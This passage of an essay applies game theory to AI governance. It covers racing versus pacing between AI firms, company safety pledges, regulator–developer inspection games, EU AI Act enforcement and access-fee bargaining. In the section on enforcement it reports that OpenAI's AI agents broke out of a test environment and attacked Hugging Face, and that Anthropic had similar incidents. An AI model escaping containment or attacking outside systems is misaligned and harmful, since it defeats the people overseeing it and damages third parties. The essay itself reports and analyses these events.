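| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing |
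| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

The middle region is a stag hunt. Both firms prefer pacing together to racing together, but neither wants to pace against a rival that will always race. Below the lower cutoff, both firms are better off racing together than pacing together, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma disappears because each firm sees and responds to its rival's speed immediately, which leaves no time to exploit a careful rival.

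### A worked example

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle region with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = ½, and choose the risk so that the effective hazard is 0.9. The cutoffs are then ½ × 1 = 0.5 and ½ × 2 = 1.0.

If two firms start even at the threshold, each with a profit rate of 1, pacing makes their profits grow at 0.5. Discounted at 3, those profits are worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40 to each firm. Racing makes profits grow at 1 but adds the hazard of 0.9, so they are worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345. Pacing is therefore worth about 16 per cent more to each firm.

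One firm may instead start with a small lead, at the threshold with a capability of 0.20, while its rival is at 0.10 and always races. If the leader slows to ½, the rival draws level after 0.2 units of time. During that time the leader is safe, but its profit does not grow, because its own progress adds as much as the rival's takes away. This safe interval is worth 0.150, and the race that follows adds 0.189 in today's terms. The total, 0.3396, is less than the 0.3448 from racing at once, so slowing leaves the leader worse off.

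If the rival had been willing to pace after catching up, the same slowdown would have been worth 0.370. The leader therefore risks losing about 0.005 for a chance to gain about 0.025, so slowing down is worthwhile if it thinks the rival is more than about 17 per cent likely to pace too. The potential loss is small in this example because the lead was small.

In the model, however, firms prefer pacing only if the hazard is large. With safety moving at half of full speed, the lower cutoff for the hazard is half the rate at which profits would grow in a joint race. If profits grew at 40 per cent a year, disaster would have to strike at a rate of at least 20 per cent a year before either firm preferred pacing. The cutoff is this high partly because the firms lose only their own profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of society's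 losses.

Faster safety work also helps, lowering the cutoffs to 0.1 and 0.2 at g = 0.9. When the hazard grows with the gap, more patient firms are more willing to pace because they give more weight to the dangerous later stages of a race. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the gap, racing remains an equilibrium at low enough risk even when safety work is nearly as fast as development.

A proposal to slow down may fail because it comes too late, even between firms that would have kept to it earlier. If the hazard is constant at 0.9 and two equally advanced firms are already above the threshold, they pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 units of time. If it would take longer, both race, because pausing would leave each firm in danger while its profits stayed flat.

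### The threat of renewed racing

Firms can also make their restraint depend on past behavior. Under a grim trigger, both firms pace, but if either departs from the agreed path, both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that, if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this strategy can sustain permanent pacing whenever both firms prefer permanent pacing to a joint race.

The threat satisfies subgame perfection for the same reason as in the repeated dilemma. Below the upper cutoff, racing is the best response to a rival that always races, so a firm that has caught its rival cheating wants to race. Above the cutoff, no firm would want to carry out the threat, but the threat is unnecessary because slowing down is worthwhile on its own.

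The punishment for breaking the agreement is the dangerous race that the agreement was supposed to prevent, which harms people who signed nothing as well as the firms. If a firm mistook a rival's ordinary progress for cheating even once, the pacing would end for good. The pacing strategy in the main theorem is more forgiving, since the firm that has fallen behind catches up and the two then continue pacing. But it relies on each firm seeing the other's position at all times.

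AI companies can examine the models that rivals release but not the ones that rivals still use only internally. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that a firm's new capabilities become visible, and begin to affect profits and danger, only after a lag L. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing then builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react, and it keeps that lead if the rival races in response.

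The table applies their formula to the same example, with a constant hazard of 0.9. It gives the value of cheating on a rival that paces until it notices and then races forever. Keeping to the agreement is worth 0.400 throughout.

| Lag | Value of cheating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 |
| 0.25 | 0.377 |
| 0.50 | 0.395 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 |
| 1.00 | 0.410 |

Pacing survives lags of up to about 0.61. At that length, the secret lead raises the cheat's profits 36 per cent above those in a level race, just enough to offset the danger. The limit is much shorter when the danger is smaller, falling to about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6, where firms prefer pacing only slightly. If the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive a lag of any length.

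Firms could therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest doing this through outside evaluators placed inside the company, such as Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. The evaluators would have to tell rivals something about that progress, because reporting only to the company would not shorten the lag.

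In the model, a firm in front earns more but never wins outright. If companies expect that the first to build a sufficiently powerful system will win for good, the game has something like a last round, and the threat of renewed racing deters less as that round approaches. There are also more than two companies, and a firm that paces with one rival may be overtaken by another. Fudenberg and Koh treat the speed of safety work as fixed, but real firms can raise it by moving staff and computing power to it, which is one of the more promising things they could do.

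### How far each pledge binds

In a Stackelberg game, a commitment has to be visible to others and hard to undo. The 2026 pledges mostly fall short on both counts, though some come closer.

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under a new policy, in force from 24 February, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is roughly how a firm behaves when it expects rivals to keep racing. The policy also resembles the pacing strategy, in which the firm in front slows down and the firm behind does not. But when two firms are level, both hold back if they follow the pacing strategy, and both continue if they follow Anthropic's new policy.

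In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that he had become convinced in recent months that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that capabilities also had to advance more slowly. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists the three steps he proposed. Companies would accept embedded evaluators, democratic governments and the industry would regulate the pace together, and the United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and it promised to do so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise. Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress.

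The two companies' promise to let in evaluators comes closer than their other promises that month to what Fudenberg and Koh's model calls for, because evaluators could shorten the lag. The blogger thezvi welcomes the promise but writes that the companies have not fully kept it. They have let evaluators in but have not given them the same access as employees, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. This is a problem because the secrets a company most wants to keep from rivals may be the ones those rivals would need to see to trust it.

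On 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the broadest agreement of the autumn, an accord with President Trump, at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures concern how a company checks itself and do not limit how fast it develops AI. A company that withdrew would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no legal action. In game theory, this is a non-cooperative game because the agreement is not enforceable, although an auditor who published findings could make later agreements easier to keep.

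On 30 November Amodei followed his call for restraint with a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which reported that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay is at least six weeks and that its main purposes are to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that smaller research and development continues and that the company will wait longer if its safety and security work is not good enough by January.

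The possible extension may matter more than the six weeks, because pacing means waiting until the safety work is done, and a fixed delay only shifts the race to a later date. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if Anthropic had stopped all work for six weeks, which it did not, a year at double speed would still bring nearly 1.8 times the previous year's progress.

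Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model in research meant to make later models more capable, but safety and security research is exempt. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its own successor without human involvement. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days and letting a qualified agency extend the wait.

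A compulsory wait of this kind would give outsiders time to examine a new model before its developer could build on it. Fudenberg and Koh's evaluators could not secure that time by themselves. If a new model can immediately help to build the next one, a secret lead grows by itself and may be too large to close by the time a rival hears of it. Two weeks is short for such an examination. Two or three months would be more useful, if the evaluators had full access from the first day.

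Diario TI describes Anthropic's own measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so they bind less than the law Amodei proposes. That law would also require risk assessments, testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and embedded evaluators at every frontier company. Officials could block the training or release of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards, though Amodei does not say where the thresholds should be. He wants a law because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone, even if most companies kept their promises.

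OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes its second principle, that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. OpenAI wants shared standards so that companies do not suffer for being more cautious.

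According to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Its example is September, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models at a real competitive disadvantage. This is the position of a stag hunt player who cooperates without knowing whether the others will. OpenAI also favours basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and promises to publish its own progress on that measure.

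That promise is useful because it would let rivals see some of OpenAI's internal progress without an inspector. But OpenAI would measure and report the figures itself, and perplexity scores from different companies are comparable only if everyone tests on the same text in the same way. A common test run by an outside body would solve most of these problems.

Neither company has said that it will speed up again if a named rival fails to slow down, or defined what it would count as cheating. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same, and the new delay drops this condition. Dropping it avoids a deadlock in which every firm waits for the others to start, but it also means that a rival loses nothing by racing through the delay.

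At least one rival has kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four frontier models released in Google's Gemini 4 family between mid-October and 18 November. This does not establish that Google is racing, because a company can release models it trained months earlier while slowing its current work. Because of this lag between training and release, outsiders cannot tell from releases alone whether a company has slowed down.

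In the worked example, Anthropic's delay was a reasonable gamble if its rivals were even moderately likely to follow. The case for delaying is weaker in a field of four or five companies, where several would have to follow, or if Anthropic had no clear lead to give up.

### Whether anyone can check the delay

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original plan to start in November or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The 14-day wait has the same problem, because Anthropic also decides which research counts as capabilities research, which has to wait, and which counts as safety research, which does not.

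Anthropic has done more than a company would need to do if it only wanted good publicity. According to Tech Trenches, it had already disclosed the delay on 26 October in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where it said that it had recently chosen to postpone pretraining by more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in the prospectus could bring legal penalties. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and is moving more than a hundred others, according to Mynavi News.

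Commenters on the forum LessWrong had the same argument under a post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining a set of models and be moving on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that such a public claim would attract whistleblowers if it were a cover for racing. A third expected Anthropic to keep its word unless superintelligence was only months away, because cheating earlier would sacrifice trust for little gain. This is an example of the final-round problem in repeated games, and it suggests that such promises are most reliable when the stakes are lowest.

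WSOC-TV reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, but this is weak evidence that investors did not regard the delay as costly. Tech Trenches notes that a large index was adding the company that same day, so funds that track the index had to buy the shares.

The evidence is good enough to believe that Anthropic moved a date. It is much harder to establish whether the company is now slower than it would otherwise have been. No prospectus or whistleblower can fully settle that question, because the answer depends on a plan that Anthropic never carried out. The more practical problem for rivals is that they have no way to know when Anthropic resumes, so a rival that wanted to match its pace would have to trust the company's announcement.

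### Who gains from shared rules

Many critics suspect the companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of stoking fear to obtain regulation that would hurt start-ups. Freedom Bunker quotes a similar argument from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, who says that regulating laboratories with large legal teams lets them write the rules and shut out newcomers. He adds that Amodei, who has much to say about keeping AI in line, says nothing about how to keep the officials who would control it in line.

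Amodei has acknowledged that his support for regulation gets Anthropic accused of regulatory capture. Some parts of his proposal count against that accusation. Diario TI reports that the law would apply to frontier companies but not smaller ones. Amodei would also let states impose stricter rules and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the regulations. A company that mainly wanted protection from competitors and lawsuits would probably have asked for the opposite on state rules and liability.

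But the exemption protects a start-up only until it reaches the frontier, when it would have to pay for audits and evaluators out of a much smaller income than Anthropic's or Google's. A waiting period that applied only to models that advance the frontier would slow the leader and help the companies behind it, which a cartel would be unlikely to choose. The objection is therefore stronger against the audit and evaluator requirements than against the waiting period.

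It also shows how Pareto optimality can mislead, because it depends on whose payoffs one counts. In the table, which uses invented numbers, two established laboratories can race, agree on safety rules, or agree on rules that also keep newcomers out.

| Outcome | Laboratory 1 | Laboratory 2 | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pacing under safety rules | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Pacing under rules that keep newcomers out | 4 | 4 | 0 |

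If only the two laboratories count, the rules that keep newcomers out are the only Pareto-optimal outcome, and both laboratories would gladly sign them. Once the start-up counts as well, the safety rules are also Pareto-optimal, because any move away from them hurts someone, so Pareto optimality does not favor either set of rules. The race is not Pareto-optimal in either case. Both laboratories' support for a set of rules does not show how those rules would affect the start-up.

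A price-fixing agreement may be Pareto-optimal for the sellers while their customers pay higher prices. Competition law deliberately keeps sellers in a prisoner's dilemma because the public gains when they undercut each other on price. But the public loses when companies compete by cutting safety precautions. An agreement among AI companies could easily protect precautions and limit price competition at the same time, and a sensible regulator would want to keep only the part about precautions.

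Other critics say the companies are asking for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that some safety experts think Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI.

Fudenberg and Koh's model gives this complaint some support, because its firms weigh a disaster only by the profits it would cost them. If the hazard in their example were 0.4 instead of 0.9, each firm would get 0.417 if both raced and 0.400 if both paced. An agreement to pace would leave both firms worse off, so neither would propose it, no matter how much everyone else stood to lose from a disaster.

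## A regulator that moves first and developers that respond

If developers earn more when they all race than when they all hold back, no voluntary agreement will slow them down. A government can change what they earn by making a rule and punishing those who break it. Because it makes the rule before developers decide how to respond, it looks like a Stackelberg leader, but the rule is a commitment only if developers expect the government to enforce it. Enforcement uses up money and goodwill, which the government may prefer to keep once a developer has broken the rule.

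### Choosing a rule by working backwards

A regulator that moves first has to work out how a developer would respond to each possible rule before it can choose the best one. Suppose the regulator can require 0, 10 or 20 weeks of safety testing before a release. With no requirement, the developer wouldn't test. It would accept 10 weeks, but at 20 it would withdraw its product from the country. A regulator that assumed the developer would always comply would choose 20 weeks and lose the product. If the regulator prefers a product with 10 weeks of testing to no product, it should choose 10.

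Zhang, Yue and Fang (2022), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance*, write this reasoning down for AI. The regulator chooses rules ω and the developer chooses a strategy π, which covers investment, research and release. The strategy determines how the developer's systems score on six measures, written μ(π): performance, robustness, explainability, fairness, privacy and security. When the regulator leads, it chooses ω to minimise

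L(μ(π*), ω), where π* is the strategy that maximises J(μ(π), c(μ(π), ω))

L is the regulator's loss from the risks of AI. J is the developer's return, which includes competitiveness and long-term value as well as profit, and c is what the rules cost the developer. When several responses are equally good for the developer, Zhang and colleagues assume it picks the one that is best for the regulator, as in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The regulator then does at least as well by moving first as it would in a Nash equilibrium of the same game, because it can commit to the choice it would have made there.

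In a second version the developer leads, choosing a strategy knowing what rules the regulator will write in response. Zhang and colleagues recommend this version for ordinary civilian uses, where regulators can't foresee how the technology will develop and mistakes do little harm. Their example of such a mistake is an online shop recommending the wrong product. They want the regulator to lead in medicine, finance, autonomous driving and military uses, and wherever an AI system's capabilities pass some threshold.

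The framework doesn't specify L or J or compute an equilibrium, so it can help a regulator organise the problem but doesn't provide a rule to adopt. It also treats leadership as a role that someone can assign. A parliament can tell developers to wait for the rules, but whether the regulator then leads depends on how developers expect it to respond if they go ahead without waiting.

### Two regulators and one model builder

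Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, simulate a game of this kind. A builder wants its model to be as accurate as possible. One regulator sets a limit on unfairness, measured in the main experiments as the gap between groups in how often the model gives a particular answer. The other sets a privacy budget, ε, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the trained model. A lower budget means stronger privacy. Both regulators charge penalties in proportion to how far a model exceeds their limits, so the builder tries to minimise

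error + a × (excess unfairness) + b × (excess privacy budget)

where a and b combine the size of each penalty with how much the builder minds paying it. If the penalties are too small, the builder pays them as a cost of doing business. If they are too large, it may not build the model at all.

Yaghini and colleagues first train many models with different settings and keep those that are Pareto-optimal in accuracy, fairness and privacy. The players then take turns adjusting the settings slightly to lower their own loss. After each turn, the program trains a model at the new settings and corrects its estimates. The process leads to a correlated equilibrium, in which players follow a shared signal, as drivers follow a traffic light, and no player gains by ignoring it. Here the signal is the set of Pareto-optimal models, which each player can estimate from its own data.

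When the regulators announced limits but no penalties, the builder broke the fairness or privacy limit in all four experiments. Yaghini and colleagues also compared games led by the regulators with games led by the builder, for models that classify faces by gender. When the builder led, its models were on average 5 percentage points more accurate and answered 5 percentage points more of the queries. Unfairness rose by only 0.02, but the privacy budget rose by 4. The budget is logarithmic, so an increase of 4 loosens the limit on one person's influence by a factor of about 55.

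Moving first therefore gave the regulators a lot more privacy with a modest loss of accuracy. But the simulated regulators always measure violations and collect the penalty, so their announcements are credible by construction. The method also keeps the players close to Pareto-optimal models, which rules out the wasteful outcomes that real regulation sometimes produces.

### An inspection game

A threat to inspect is hard to make credible, because the regulator has to pay for inspections and usually hopes to find nothing. In the game below, a developer completes or skips its safety tests, and a regulator inspects or does not. The developer gets 0 for complying, 10 for skipping tests undetected and −40 if caught. Inspecting lowers the regulator's payoff by 2. A skipped test lowers it by 30 if undetected and by 10 if the inspection catches it in time. Each cell lists the developer's payoff first.

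| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Developer skips | −40, −12 | 10, −30 |

If the regulator and the developer choose at the same time, no pair of single actions is an equilibrium. The developer complies if it expects an inspection and doesn't if it expects none. The regulator inspects if it expects the developer not to comply, and otherwise saves the money.

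In the only equilibrium, therefore, both sides randomize. If the regulator inspects with probability p, the developer expects 10(1 − p) − 40p from skipping and 0 from complying, and these are equal when p is 0.2. If the developer skips with probability q, the regulator expects −2 − 10q from inspecting and −30q from not inspecting. These are equal when q is 0.1, and the regulator's expected payoff is then −3.

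Suppose the regulator can commit to inspecting with probability 0.2. The developer is then indifferent between complying and not complying. If it complies, the regulator's expected payoff is −0.4, because each inspection lowers its payoff by 2. The regulator doesn't have to rely on an indifferent developer choosing to comply. If it commits to a probability of 0.21 instead, complying is strictly better for the developer, and the regulator's expected payoff falls only to −0.42.

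The regulator inspects exactly as often as before, so the gain of 2.6 comes entirely from the developer no longer skipping tests. In the simultaneous game, the regulator would have reason to stop inspecting if the developer always complied, so the developer must skip some tests for inspections to be worthwhile. It skips one test in ten, and each skipped test lowers the regulator's payoff by 26 on average, which gives an average loss of 2.6 per test. A committed regulator inspects even when it expects to find nothing, so the developer can always comply without inspections stopping. The developer gets 0 in both games, so the commitment leaves neither side worse off.

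Commitment also changes the effect of a larger fine. Suppose the developer loses 90 instead of 40 when caught. In the simultaneous game it still skips one test in ten, because that rate depends only on the regulator's payoffs. The regulator inspects half as often, and its payoff stays at −3. If the regulator can commit, the higher fine lets it keep full compliance at half the cost. Without commitment, cheaper inspections improve safety more than bigger fines do, since halving the cost of an inspection to 1 would halve the rate of skipping.

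### The temptation to stop inspecting

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one when made but its maker would rather abandon it when the time comes to act. The inspection plan is an example. Once the developer has done its tests, an inspection costs 2 and finds nothing, so the regulator would prefer to cancel it. A developer that expects the cancellation skips its tests, and the two are back in the simultaneous game.

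Reputation can help a regulator keep its word. Cancelling one inspection saves it 2, but if developers notice and stop believing it, it loses 2.6 in every later year. Keeping its word is therefore worthwhile if it values a payoff next year at more than about 43 per cent of the same payoff this year. However, developers can see only which inspections take place, not the probability behind them. With five developers, a regulator that honestly inspects each with probability 0.2 will inspect nobody in about a third of years, so a year without inspections is weak evidence that it has stopped trying. A public lottery or a law fixing a minimum number of inspections a year would be easier to check.

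### The European Union's powers and fines

The European Union's AI Act is the most developed attempt to lead in this way. It has taken effect in phases since August 2024, and its rules include duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three escalating powers. The office can demand documents and information. If those are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself, with access to source code. It can then require a company to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, withdraw the model from the market. During an investigation, a company can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

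The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine companies that intentionally or negligently break the rules, mishandle a request for information, refuse access for an evaluation or ignore a required measure. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent for withholding information or access, but the article sets the same maximum for all of these violations. The Commission must hear the company before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

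Christoph calculates that 3 per cent of annual turnover would exceed €9 billion for Google's owner, Alphabet, but the fine is a weaker deterrent than it sounds. A company with a one-in-five chance of being caught, fined the maximum and stripped of its gain does better to comply only if non-compliance would earn it less than 0.75 per cent of that turnover, or about three days' revenue. Even if detection and the maximum fine were certain, the limit would be about 11 days' revenue, and less for a fast-growing company, because the fine depends on last year's turnover. A month's head start on a rival could easily be worth more. The power to take a model off the market is probably the stronger threat, although the Commission may be more reluctant to use it.

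The companies' duties began a year before the AI Office could enforce them. During that year, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models signed a voluntary code of practice and began to implement it. A developer in the inspection game would have skipped its tests all year. Real companies may have cared about their reputations or expected later inspections to cover that year. The Commission also gave them a reason to sign by promising signatories more trust and telling others to expect more requests for information. Zhang and colleagues call a game with such rewards an incentive game, in which the leader benefits by offering something that directly benefits only the follower.

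### Enforcement in the first months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, within four weeks of gaining its powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the office asked about security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. Mätzler writes *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* as a representative of such companies and calls the earlier supervision very cooperative. The requests showed them that the office now expected their paperwork to be ready.

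A harder test came over the summer, when AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported similar events. The Commission sent both companies further questions on 6 November. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

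The inspection game assumes that an inspection always finds a skipped test. If it instead finds one only half the time, the regulator has to inspect with probability 0.4 to deter skipping. If it finds fewer than one in five, even inspecting every time would not deter skipping at the same penalty. A request for information is cheap, but it mostly reveals what the company already knows and chooses to write down. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports on an open letter in which European civil society groups say that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for instance on how much computing power a company uses.

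Verification requires qualified staff, but Christoph says that the unit supervising the riskiest models is small and that few outsiders are qualified to evaluate them. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. If a shortage of evaluators raised the cost of an inspection from 2 to 6, developers would skip three times as often under a regulator that could not commit.

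In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far sent only requests for information. Whether the Act covers the incidents is also disputed. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) says that lawyers contest the Act's reach, and Bloomberg notes that the Act exempts research, although the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

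Four months is too short to call the AI Office timid. Christoph compares it with the enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. In that law's first year, the Commission opened cases against several companies but fined none. He argues that platforms nevertheless began to take the law more seriously. The AI Office has kept to a similar pace with fewer staff and a less friendly American government. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, so a fine could lead to trade losses for the EU. That makes the threat of a fine less credible, because developers know that the Commission would have to accept those losses after the harm was already done.

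### A deadline that moved

The EU has already retreated from one of its announced moves. The AI Act places separate duties on high-risk AI systems, which include hiring tools. In July 2025 nearly 50 chief executives of European companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on parts of the Act (Agence Europe, *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*). Alphabet, Meta, the French AI developer Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML also pressed for delay (Citizen Digital, *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules*). The Commission's spokesperson answered that there would be no pause or grace period because the law set the deadlines (Reuters, *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*, 2025). In September another official told the European Parliament that a general moratorium was "not on the table" (Euronews, *EU Commission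 rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*, 2025).

Two months later the Commission proposed a postponement. The Council and Parliament agreed on it in May 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and it became law that summer. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for systems built into regulated products now begin on 2 August 2028.

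This looks like time inconsistency. A firm deadline was the best announcement while companies were deciding whether to prepare, but as it approached, the regulator had a stronger reason not to enforce it against companies that were unprepared. A more innocent explanation is that the regulator was responding to new information, because nobody yet knew how to follow the rule. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that companies were worried because the technical standards and guidelines they needed were still insufficient. The two explanations can reinforce each other, since a company that expects a delay has less reason to prepare, and unprepared companies make a delay more likely.

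The postponement did not change the duties on general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement of those duties began on time. The postponement should therefore make frontier developers only somewhat more doubtful of the EU's commitment. Changing the high-risk deadlines also took the EU's institutions more than half a year, in public. The Commission can be lenient with a particular company much more quietly, because Article 101 allows it to impose fines but does not require it to. The EU's commitment is therefore stronger on what the rules are than on how often it will enforce them.

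### Audits as an alternative

Illinois law requires developers to submit to audits whether or not an official thinks one is worthwhile that year, which reduces the regulator's temptation to save money on inspections. In the inspection game, an audit that always takes place deters developers from skipping tests if it has more than a one-in-five chance of exposing a skipped test and exposure leads to the penalty.

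That moves the problem to the auditors. If the developer chooses and pays its own auditor, an auditor that finds too much may lose a client, so the state has to check the auditors. This is probably a smaller job than checking the developers directly, since one auditor may examine several developers and has its own reputation to protect. But an auditor without deep access to a model could sign off every year and still miss most of what matters.

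The European approach is closer to this than it first appears. Virkkunen told ECO that the Act obliges companies with very capable models to have outside experts test them, and the August requests were for information on how they had done so. The two approaches work well together because a regulator can use evidence from routine audits to decide where to inspect.

### Whether developers lead instead

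Developers could be the real leaders, because they decide when to release a model and the regulator then has to decide what to do about a product that millions of people may already use. In the inspection game, a developer that could publicly commit to how often it skipped tests would choose just under one in ten. At that rate, the regulator would not find inspections worth their cost, so the developer's payoff would rise from 0 to nearly 1, while the regulator's would stay at about −3.

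The objection is right that writing a law first does not by itself make a government the leader. When a company lets anyone download a model's weights, regulators have to take that decision as given, because nobody can recall every copy. Offering the model only through the company's own servers is a much weaker commitment, since the Commission can order the company to withdraw it.

Lobbying changes the rule before anyone has to respond to it, so the rule a regulator announces may already reflect what developers wanted. For example, the chief executives' letter of July 2025 asked for relief on both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The companies obtained a delay of 16 months for stand-alone high-risk systems, 12 months for those built into regulated products and none for general-purpose models. Timing may explain part of the difference, since the duties on general-purpose models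 were due to begin within a month of the letter, and the high-risk duties more than a year later.

So the leader can differ by issue. The EU leads on documentation, where it set the requirements and is now pursuing the companies that ignored them. Developers lead on model capability and release dates. In the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic had decided how to contain their agents before the Commission had said clearly what it expected of internal tests. If the planned proceedings produce a clear requirement, developers will have to take it into account in the next round of tests, and the Commission will lead on that issue too.

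## Access fees between a model provider and the firms that build on it

Many companies that sell AI products did not train the models inside them. A travel agency that wants a chatbot, or a start-up with a coding tool, buys access from a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A court would enforce their contract, so the firm and the provider are in a cooperative game. Both gain from a deal, and they have to agree on how much of the gain the provider gets as a fee.

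The Nash bargaining solution selects the agreement with the largest product of the parties' gains. Negotiators don't actually multiply their gains, so the rule needs a justification. Nash gave one in 1950, and economists added a better one in the 1980s.

### Why the gains are multiplied

Nash described a bargaining problem by its disagreement point and its feasible set, which contains every pair of payoffs that the parties could reach by agreement. He assumed that if two agreements are possible, a lottery between them is possible too, and that at least one agreement makes both parties better off than no deal. He then listed four conditions, or axioms, that a settlement should meet:

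- The parties do not settle on an agreement if another would make one of them better off and neither worse off.
- If swapping the two parties would leave the problem unchanged, they get equal payoffs.
- Measuring one party's payoffs in different units, or from a different zero, does not change which agreement they choose.
- If some agreements that they would have rejected become unavailable, they still choose the same one.

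The product rule is the only one that meets all four axioms. To see why, let P be the agreement with the largest product of gains in a given bargaining problem. The third axiom lets us choose units in which each party gets 0 without a deal and 1 at P. No feasible agreement can then have payoffs that add up to more than 2. If one did, the parties could give it a small chance in a lottery with P and raise the product of their gains above 1, which is already the largest product possible.

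In a larger problem, the parties could reach every pair of payoffs that adds up to 2 or less. Their positions in it are identical, so they get equal payoffs, and by the first axiom those payoffs add up to 2. They therefore choose P, where each gets 1. The original problem is this larger one with some of the rejected agreements removed, so by the fourth axiom they still choose P.

Suppose a provider and an application firm can earn 100 a year together. Without a deal, the provider would earn 20 from its own app and the firm would earn 30 from a product without AI, so a deal adds 50. The product of their gains is largest when each gains 25, which gives the provider 45 and the firm 55. Splitting the whole 100 equally would give gains of 30 and 20, whose product is 600 instead of 625.

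Economists often drop the second axiom and maximise

(u₁ − d₁)^φ × (u₂ − d₂)^(1 − φ)

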